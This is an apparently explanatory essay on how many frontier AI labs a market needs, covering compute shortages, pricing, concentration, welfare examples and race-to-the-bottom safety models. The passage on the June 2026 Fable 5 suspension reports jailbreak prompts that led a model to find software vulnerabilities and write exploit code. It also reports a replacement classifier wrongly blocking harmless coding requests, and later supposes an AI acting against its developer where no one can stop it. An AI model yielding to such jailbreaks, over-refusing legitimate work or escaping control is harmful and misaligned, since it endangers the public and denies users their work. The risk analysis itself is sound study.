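# How many frontier AI labs should there be, and what does a shortage of computing power do to competition between them?

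## What is a frontier lab, and why do all of them need the same chips?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. In December 2026, a handful of companies fit that description, most of them American. They compete for customers, researchers and compute, which means the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models, together with the hardware that supplies it. Compute is expensive, and in 2026 there is less of it than the labs want to buy. This shortage complicates the old competition-policy question of how many rivals a market needs. Customers usually do better with several sellers than with one, but if all the sellers depend on the same short supply of chips, some of what each gains may be taken from another.

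### The companies at the frontier

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the three best public models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. In mid-November 2026, the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

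The ranking of the leading labs changes often. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first, with Google's best model eight points behind. A day later, Google released a new model to selected users, and it took first place (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed Google again (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of high-value work such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading.

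Meta, SpaceX and Amazon come next. SpaceX owns the lab that Elon Musk founded as xAI, now SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. These companies can match the leaders on particular jobs. In October, Artificial Analysis scored both Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Wonder above Google's then-leading model on long office tasks. They also undercut the leaders on price. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) lists $6 for a million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Amazon (2026) tested its new model, Ergo, on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. Ergo solved 65% at the first attempt, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85%, and Amazon had no reason to tilt these figures against itself. Ergo did beat the previous generation of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

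Ergo is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its trained parameters and run it. The best-known Chinese models, from companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, are also open-weight. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days these models were behind the frontier by looking up when a public closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Raschka notes that labs may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps could be longer.

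The distance in points depends heavily on the test. In late October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi had overtaken even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. Within days, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, in which 60% of the score depends on private questions or held-out answers, and Kimi fell 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Private questions are harder to train for, which may explain some of the drop. But the new version also added scientific tasks, and Artificial Analysis found Kimi weak at those.

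Even so, the field is crowded by the standards of 2023. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, recall that their first draft, from September 2023, described a market with a single model well ahead, OpenAI's GPT-4. Fourteen months later they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had gone from its founding to third place in 17 months. (The count flatters the market a little, since OpenAI had not stood still, and passing its 2023 model in 2024 did not put a lab at the frontier.)

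The number of frontier labs therefore depends on how close to the frontier a lab must be to count. In July 2026, the investor's essay *The Warring States Period* counted ten labs working at scale: five American, four Chinese and Mistral in France. A strict reading of the December test scores gives three.

### Three uses for one chip

Nearly all of this work runs on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A lab uses them for training, research experiments and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters on enormous amounts of data. Before that, researchers run experiments to find which new designs, data mixtures and training settings are worth using at full size. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it brings in the revenue. All three consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers,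 so they need the same hardware.

Experiments take a large share of a lab's compute. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel (no relation) estimates that a leading lab puts about 50% of its compute into research, 10% into developing the models it will release and 40% into inference. The main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model drew less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had several gigawatts.

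Once a model has been trained, a second company can run a copy without taking anything from the first. Economists call such goods non-rivalrous, and Korinek and Vipra apply the term to AI models. Time on a chip, however, is rivalrous. If Anthropic's researchers are using an hour of it, neither Anthropic's customers nor OpenAI can use that hour, and no one can store it for later.

*China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights that same month, which would let other companies serve the model on their own machines. It could give away the weights at almost no cost, even though it lacked the chips to serve more subscribers itself.

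Richer labs face the same choice on a larger scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Dwarkesh Patel a simplified example early in 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. A lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and research and half on inference. The inference supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a $50 billion profit. But the lab had to order the data centres before it knew how much demand there would be. If demand is higher than expected, serving customers takes up chips meant for research, so profits rise but the next model is weaker. If demand is lower, the researchers have plenty of compute but the company loses money.

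In Amodei's account, then, demand determines how labs divide their compute between research and serving customers. Dylan Patel thinks labs have more control over this, and that during 2026 they were already giving research a growing share of their new compute even though customers would have paid for it. The two accounts are compatible if a lab can free up chips for research by turning customers away or raising prices.

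### From chip design to lab

It takes several companies to make an accelerator. Nvidia is the largest designer, and Google and Amazon also design them. Most of these companies own no chip factories, so they send their designs to a manufacturer, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

The processor also needs memory beside it that can supply data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for this memory. Dwarkesh Patel quotes an estimate that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation requires about 61,000 wafers of processors and other logic chips, and 170,000 wafers of memory.

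Finished chips go into servers, and servers go into a data centre, whose owner has to find land, a building, cooling and a very large supply of electricity. A cloud company rents the servers to the lab. Often the cloud company also owns the data centre, as with the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to Dylan Patel, a lab usually signs a contract for capacity that does not exist yet, and the cloud company shows the contract to lenders to get a loan that pays for construction.

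Because of this chain, labs compete for the same supplies even when they choose different chip designers. A lab can switch from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs, but TSMC makes both chips, and both need memory from the same few firms. Even Chinese labs are only partly independent of these suppliers. China has its own chip factories and memory makers, but according to Dylan Patel, its AI industry in 2026 still relied mostly on smuggled chips, processors that TSMC had made without knowing they were for the Chinese company Huawei, and memory from Samsung.

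Several companies also sit at more than one level of the chain:

- **Google** designs TPUs, runs a cloud and trains Gemini. It also sells TPUs to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini, and rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX.
- **Amazon** designs chips, runs the largest cloud and sells Anthropic's models through it. With Ergo it now has a competing model as well, which it optimized for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).
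- **SpaceX** trains Grok in its own data centres and rents spare capacity to Anthropic and Google.
- **OpenAI**, mainly a buyer of compute until now, has begun to build capacity with chips of its own design.

When Google sells a TPU to Anthropic, it is also deciding not to use that TPU for Gemini, a choice that a supplier without its own model doesn't face.

### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures a lab's size by the electricity its AI hardware draws. A reader commenting on *The Warring States Period* estimated that one gigawatt corresponds to roughly 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about two gigawatts or a little less, and Dylan Patel expected both to end the year above five. Most leading Chinese labs have 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts.

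A gigawatt of compute costs about $10 to 15 billion a year. Amodei gave that range to Dwarkesh Patel, and Dylan Patel's figure of $10 to 15 million per megawatt is equivalent. Under a long-term contract, the price is about $12 billion per gigawatt a year, according to the reader's comment. That is $30,000 a year for each chip, or a little under $3.50 an hour. At these prices, a lab with five gigawatts pays $50 to 75 billion a year.

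This rent is different from the cost of construction. Dylan Patel says that people usually quote $40 to 50 billion to build a gigawatt, and that this covers only the servers and networking, not the building or the power plant. The two figures are consistent, since five years' rent at $12 billion a year is $60 billion, enough to pay for the hardware and leave something for electricity, the building and profit.

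Some labs pay more than the long-term price. SpaceX had machines already running when Anthropic wanted them, and charged $1.25 billion a month for 300 megawatts. That works out to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, about four times the usual rate.

### Two labs and a hundred chips

Suppose two labs, A and B, rent 50 chips each. A chip costs $30,000 a year to rent, and customers pay $50,000 a year for what it produces, so each lab makes a profit of $1 million a year. Both have more customers than they can serve.

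If the supplier has spare chips, A can rent ten more and raise its profit to $1.2 million. B still makes $1 million and can rent ten more itself whenever it likes. The labs' combined gain rises from $2 million to $2.2 million, and nobody is worse off. A contest is positive-sum if the parties' total gain can grow in this way.

If the supply is fixed at 100 chips, A can get to 60 only if B drops to 40. A then makes a profit of $1.2 million and B makes $800,000, so the total stays at $2 million. This contest is zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain is always another's equal loss.

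Chips have also become the binding constraint, meaning that their shortage limits output and more of any other input helps little. If an investor gave A another million dollars, or A hired twice as many engineers, the two labs together would still run 100 chips, though the money might win A some of B's.

The shortage also raises the cost of research. Suppose A wants ten chips for a year-long experiment. When chips are plentiful, it rents ten more for $300,000 and keeps serving all its customers. During a shortage, if B won't give up any chips, A has to use ten that were serving customers and lose $500,000 of revenue. That lost revenue is the experiment's opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the chips. A pays rent on those ten chips whether they serve customers or run the experiment, so the rent isn't an added cost of the experiment. The same experiment now costs two-thirds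 more, although the increase doesn't appear on any invoice.

The example oversimplifies in two ways. It treats the supply of chips as fixed, but in 2026 the supply was growing, only more slowly than the labs' demand. It also assumes that A and B earn the same amount from each chip. If A could earn $60,000 from each, then moving ten chips from B to A would add $300,000 to A's gain and take $200,000 from B's, raising the total by $100,000. A fixed supply always makes the contest zero-sum in chips, but whether it is also zero-sum in money depends on how much each lab can earn from them.

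## What do customers gain from having several labs, and what does the duplication cost?

Suppose for now that chips are plentiful, so any lab can rent as many as it can pay for. Rival labs then push prices down, build models that are good at different things and try different research ideas. If one lab's model goes offline, customers can switch to another's. But every lab pays for its own research and training, and much of that work repeats what the other labs are doing.

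### Prices

By December 2025, customers could buy the performance of the best 2023 models for about a thousandth of its original price, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models.

Competition is only part of the reason for this. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes almost all of the fall in costs to better software and model design, which a monopolist would also have wanted. But a monopolist would have had less reason to pass the savings on, and the timing of the price cuts suggests that rivals mattered. Du found that the price trend changed most sharply in May 2024. That month, the Chinese lab DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents per million input tokens (the text a customer sends to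 the model), and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5.

Something similar happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1 in late 2024. A few months later, DeepSeek offered its R1 model for 55 cents. Du infers that o1's price reflected market power, since DeepSeek couldn't have charged so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. The price difference doesn't prove this, because R1 may have been cheaper to run than o1, and DeepSeek may have been willing to lose money on it, but customers got the lower price in any case.

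A cheap rival can help customers who never use it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored Chinese prices since early 2025, including for users who stayed with other labs. Those labs had to charge less because their customers could leave.

Competition has done less to lower the price of the best models. Du finds that prices halve about every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.6 years among mid-priced ones, but finds no clear trend among models above $5 per million input tokens. This is partly because Du sorts models by price, so a top model that drops below $5 leaves the expensive group and its price cut doesn't count there.

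More recent prices suggest that rivals do restrain the leaders. In a September 2026 price list in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each offer a model at $2 per million input tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that the effective price of OpenAI's models had fallen 38% since the start of August, and Anthropic's 22%. Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year, but an analyst told Fortune that its edge was "wearing down". In November, Anthropic cut the price of its best model by a fifth. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million input tokens now cost $8 instead of the $10 it charged for Fable 5.1, and a million output tokens cost $40 instead of $50.

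### Different models, different research

Labs' models are not interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every kind of work, and that customers often preferred different models for different jobs even when the models had similar test scores. Programmers mostly chose models near the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. A new Sonnet model from Anthropic took customers mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other labs.

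Customers benefit from this variety, but it also weakens price competition. A lab can charge more when its users see no close substitute. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores, yet they never reached 30% of the tokens sold on OpenRouter. Many buyers evidently pay for qualities that the tests don't measure.

Few companies mix models much. In a typical month of 2025, about half of the firms in the Azure data used only one model, and most of the others used a single model for more than 90% of their work. So a typical firm gains from variety by choosing the lab that suits it best and being able to switch later. Some firms do switch. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point.

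Several labs can also pursue different lines of research. Anton Korinek warns in *Neural Network Effects*, an INET essay, that fewer independent labs would mean less varied approaches to AI, which could leave consumers worse off. Outsiders can contribute too. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the calculation per token by a factor of 18. DeepSeek didn't invent this kind of design, but it pushed it further than most and published the result.

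One large company could fund all of these approaches, but a company that already earns money from one method has less to gain from replacing it, as the economist Kenneth Arrow argued about monopolists in 1962. Korinek and Vipra describe how OpenAI responded to rivals by repeatedly releasing an update soon after another lab had taken first place on a public leaderboard. It made seven updates in under 20 months, and the cost of a given amount of output fell by 92%.

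### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, customers lost access to the best model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later, as Kahn (2026) reported, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

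The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in showing this, but it named the models it had tested.

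Customers felt the effects immediately. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers found automated tasks frozen halfway through and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organizations, numbering over 100 according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, in exchange for smoother future releases.

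The episode supports the case for several labs less strongly than it first seems to, because the order left Anthropic's other models running and customers could have fallen back on Claude Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. A rival would have mattered more if all of Anthropic's models had gone offline. Customers may also have to adapt their software before switching, because labs use different formats for connecting models to outside tools, as *Token Economics for LLM Agents* points out.

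Having several labs doesn't help much if the same event hits all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval that June, and was at first released only as a limited preview. Anthropic argued that applying the Fable 5 standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases. A failure at a shared cloud company or chip supplier could have a similar effect. Customers are best protected when labs have different suppliers and answer to different governments, which helps explain why some customers turned to Chinese models.

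### The case for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Water supply is the usual example, since a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes down the same streets.

Korinek and Vipra think AI has some of the same features. A lab pays a large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller one to adapt it to particular uses, and then relatively little for each answer. If training costs $1 billion and one lab serves a billion people, training costs $1 per person. If two labs each train a model and split the customers evenly, that rises to $2. Economists call it an economy of scale when the cost per customer falls as a firm serves more people. There are also economies of scope, because a lab can use the same model to edit text, plan holidays and check code instead of training a separate one for each industry.

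Training costs have also been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used for frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold a year. If the cost of a frontier model grows faster than the market, the market can support fewer labs. They suspect the industry had already realized this by 2024, when Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a smaller lab, Inflection, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

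The sums in 2026 are much larger. If a five-gigawatt lab puts 60% of its compute into research and model development, in line with Dylan Patel's estimate, that work costs $30 to 45 billion a year, not counting the cost of serving customers. Each additional lab of that size spends the same amount again.

Some of this spending pays for the variety of research described above, so it isn't all waste. But secrecy makes the duplication worse. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, most labs shared their findings about model design fairly freely. Korinek and Vipra say that competition has since ended this habit, so one lab may spend months of compute discovering what another already knows.

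They don't conclude that monopoly is inevitable. The market is growing along with the cost of training, and in 2024 they thought it was unclear which would grow faster. AI also lacks the strong network effects that helped create monopolies in social media. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up.

Other forces could still tip the market towards one lab. Users are slow to switch, and their conversations provide some training data. More importantly, a lab with a better model can use it to speed up its research and build a better successor sooner than its rivals. If each improvement makes the next one easier, a small lead could grow into a permanent one.

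So far, market shares have moved the other way. Du measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. Du's figure for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. (Du calls this "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500. The US competition agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, which would put the market back in the highly concentrated group.)

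Fewer companies have entered at the top. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 companies making models at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most of the newcomers made open-weight models, and the number of closed-model companies stayed roughly the same.

### Three or four firms

In his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei predicted that AI, like cloud computing, would have "three, maybe four" lasting players. A new cloud company needs enormous capital and rare skills. An investor with $100 billion would be betting that they could learn to do what the existing firms do, and their entry would reduce the profits that had attracted them.

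Amodei expects these few firms to stay profitable because of what economists call Cournot competition. Each firm decides how much to produce, treating its rivals' output as fixed, and the price settles where customers buy everything produced. A firm that produces more sells more but also lowers the price of everything it already sells, so it stops expanding before the price falls to cost. With more firms, each has a smaller share of sales and loses less when the price falls, so the price ends up closer to cost.

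In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the market looked more like Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices, than Cournot competition, in which they choose quantities. In Bertrand's model, two firms that sell the same product and can each serve every customer have a reason to undercut each other until the price equals the cost. But David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which choose their capacity first and then compete on price can still end up with Cournot's result. AI labs are in a similar position, because they order compute long before they know what they will be able to charge.

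Patel objected that three leading labs already existed and were losing money. Amodei answered with a simplified example in which a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses money even though each model is profitable. Amodei expects the losses to end once training costs stop growing so fast.

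Patel also argued that a lab can charge a premium only while its model is better than the alternatives, so profits would require continual progress. Amodei thinks labs can avoid this because their models differ more in style and strengths than cloud services do. The evidence on customer switching gives this view some support.

The comparison with cloud computing is imperfect because Moonshot and others give away models that are only months behind the frontier, while cloud companies don't give away data centres. These free models can limit what three or four leading labs charge, even if no new company joins them. Amodei raises the possibility that AI models could learn to build other AI models. That skill could spread through the economy and remove the barriers to entry, though he thinks it would do the same in every other industry.

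### How many labs are best?

A small example compares the benefit of lower prices with the cost of duplicated training. Suppose customers buy Q units of AI work at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars, and each unit costs $20 to produce. If *n* identical labs compete as Cournot described, each produces 80/(*n* + 1) units, and the price is 20 + 80/(*n* + 1) dollars.

The customers' surplus is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. The total surplus is the customers' surplus plus the labs' profits. Training costs each lab $100, however much it sells.

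| Labs | Price | Profit per lab before training | Customers' surplus | Total surplus before training | Total surplus after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 | $2,300 |
| 2 | $46.67 | $711 | $1,422 | $2,844 | $2,644 |
| 3 | $40.00 | $400 | $1,800 | $3,000 | $2,700 |
| 4 | $36.00 | $256 | $2,048 | $3,072 | $2,672 |
| 7 | $30.00 | $100 | $2,450 | $3,150 | $2,450 |

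Ignoring training costs, every additional lab benefits society, but by less than the one before. The second adds $444, the third $156 and the fourth $72. Since training costs each lab $100, society does best with three.

Yet a fourth lab would want to enter, because it would earn $256, pay $100 for training and keep $156. More labs could follow until there were seven, each earning just enough to cover its training, and an eighth would lose money.

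N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston explained this gap in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986). A new firm counts all of its sales as a gain, including those it takes from rivals, an effect the paper calls business stealing. With three labs, each sells 20 units. With four, each sells 16. Of the fourth lab's 16 units, 12 come from the other three labs and only four are new. Those four units are worth $72 more than they cost to produce, which is less than the $100 cost of training.

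Customers would still prefer seven labs to three, because the price falls from $40 to $30 and their surplus rises by $650. But the labs' combined profit after training costs falls from $900 to zero, so society as a whole loses $250.

The best number of labs also depends on the cost of training relative to the size of the market. If training cost $200 per lab, two labs would be best. At $500, one would be best, although two could still cover their costs. The best number would stay the same if the market and the cost of training both grew tenfold, so it matters a great deal which grows faster.

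### What the example leaves out

In the example, every lab sells the same product. If models differ, a new lab can help customers whom no existing model served well, and its revenue won't capture all of that benefit. Mankiw and Whinston showed that with enough variety, too few firms can enter rather than too many. The example also fixes the cost of training, but a lab that spends more can build a better model. With three labs, each earns $400 that it could spend on training, while with seven, each earns only $100. Some customers might prefer three excellent models to seven mediocre ones.

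Innovation could easily change the result. Going from three labs to four costs society $28, or about 1% of the total. If the fourth lab's ideas, or the pressure it put on the others, made each unit of AI work worth 40 cents more to customers, four labs would be better than three. A monopoly could also beat three labs, but only if pooling everybody's researchers and chips made each unit worth more than about $6.40 extra. Nobody can measure such effects precisely enough to say that three labs are better than four.

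The example also assumes that every lab can expand as much as it likes at $20 a unit, which would be impossible if the supply of chips were fixed. It leaves out safety risks too. If an additional lab pushed the others to release models with less testing, the people harmed might not be any lab's customers, and neither the price nor the labs' profits would reflect the damage.

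## Does rivalry between labs make disasters more or less likely?

A lab that skips a month of safety testing can release its model a month earlier. If the model then helps someone make a biological weapon, or acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it, most of the victims will have no connection with the lab. Competition rewards speed, so it could lead labs to take more of these risks. But it could also reward a lab for being safer than its rivals, and having several labs means more attempts to work out how to make AI safe.

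### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

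A team gains one point by dropping every precaution, and the best possible team starts μ points ahead of the worst. When μ is high, then, skill matters more than risk-taking.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

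Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If all teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε of risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

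When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its caution depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety level Δ below the leader's. It gives up once the leader has lowered its own safety level to Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Extra teams raise that chance because they usually narrow the gap between the top two.

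In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the most risk, so disasters happen mainly when even the winner is weak.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster. In the fierce race, skill matters little and enmity is at its maximum (μ = 2, *e* = 1). In the mild race, skill matters more and enmity is lower (μ = 6, *e* = 0.5).

| What each team knows | Fierce race, two teams | Fierce race, five teams | Mild race, two teams | Mild race, five teams |
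|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Extra teams usually add danger, except in a mild race where each team knows only its own strength, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's strength, including their own, since a lab that can't see a rival close behind has less reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge and building trust between them, though they acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

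### Which assumptions do the work?

In the model, the race has one prize, and the teams that lose get no second chance. Losing the lead does less harm in the 2026 market. First place on Artificial Analysis' index changed hands twice in three weeks in autumn 2026, and the labs that lost it kept their customers. The model fits better if an AI that speeds up its own development could turn a short lead into a permanent one, as some people at the labs expect.

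The model also treats precautions purely as a handicap. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) drops this assumption. Two developers compete over many rounds, each choosing whether to take precautions, and share the market in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer may be found out, in which case nobody adopts its product. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, it takes two-thirds of the market from a careful rival instead of half. But once the chance of exposure is above one in four, its expected share drops below half. This calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, both of which make skipping precautions more attractive. Outside inspection can therefore change which strategy is more profitable, even if the number of labs stays the same.

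Two other assumptions in the 2013 model may bias its results in opposite directions. The first is that only the winner can cause a disaster. A real lab in fourth place could cause one too, so the model may understate the danger of having many labs. The second is that complete safety is always available, and a team without rivals would choose it. A real monopolist might not know how to make its AI safe, and it might stop trying to find out if nobody could embarrass it, so the model may also understate the danger of having only one lab.

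*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that racing changes behaviour. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last choice, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This matches the version of the model in which weak teams gamble. Participants in an experiment have no customers, regulators or lawsuits to worry about, so the result is weaker evidence about what companies do.

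### The most optimistic lab decides

Labs could cause harm even if they had no wish to beat each other. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take an action that affects the rest, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The decision therefore falls to whoever has the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

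Suppose that releasing a certain model would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that no lab is greedy or biased. Each lab estimates the value independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. One lab would wrongly release it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one lab does so is 40% with three labs, about 50% with four and 58% with five.

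The remedy is for each lab to be more cautious than it would be alone. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, two agents should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54, and four only if they estimate it to be above 1. Labs could also share their evidence before deciding. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the problem comes from ignoring one's fallibility, not from group decisions as such. But a lab that corrects for this must guess how many others face the same choice, and it gives up revenue whenever it holds back.

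Real labs differ from these well-meaning agents in two ways, with opposite effects. They run similar tests and read the same research, so their errors are correlated, which makes a single wild overestimate less likely. But they also earn money from releases, which pushes all their estimates up. The number of agents is uncertain too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at human-level general AI. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though most of the 72 were far from the frontier.

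*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without waiting for society's consent are, on balance, useful. That claim is easier to accept when somebody can undo a mistake. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, but no company can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The curse also works in reverse. When a plan needs everyone's agreement, one mistaken refusal can block it, as a single veto can block a resolution in the United Nations Security Council. If labs ever need a unanimous agreement to slow down, each additional lab is one more that could refuse.

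### Ten per cent per lab

Suppose each lab has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 10% with one lab, 27% with three (1 − 0.9³) and 41% with five (1 − 0.9⁵).

The effect of having more labs depends heavily on how independent their risks are. If all the labs rely on the same flawed method, either all of them fail or none do, and the number of labs makes no difference. The middle column below assumes a 5% chance of a flaw that every lab shares, plus separate risks that bring each lab's total to 10%.

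| Labs | Separate risks | Partly shared risks | Fully shared risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |

Labs share many weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, found that none had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also found that almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that nearly all had paid too little attention to the risks of using models internally before release.

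Shared risks lower the numbers in the table, but they make it more likely that all three labs fail. The chance of that is one in a thousand if the risks are separate and one in ten if they are fully shared. If all three fail, no unaffected lab is left to notice the problem or help repair the damage.

Having more labs can also lower the risk if one lab's success protects the others. Suppose each lab has a 50% chance of discovering a safety method that removes the danger, and that every lab copies it in time. With one lab, the risk of disaster falls from 10% to 5%. With three labs, the chance that all of them miss the method is one in eight, so the risk falls from 27% to 3.4%. With five labs it is 1.3%. But if each lab has only a 10% chance of finding the method, the risks for one, three and five labs are 9%, 20% and 24%, and one lab is safest again. Three labs are safer than one only if each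 has a better than 39% chance of success, which is high for a method that has to remove the danger entirely.

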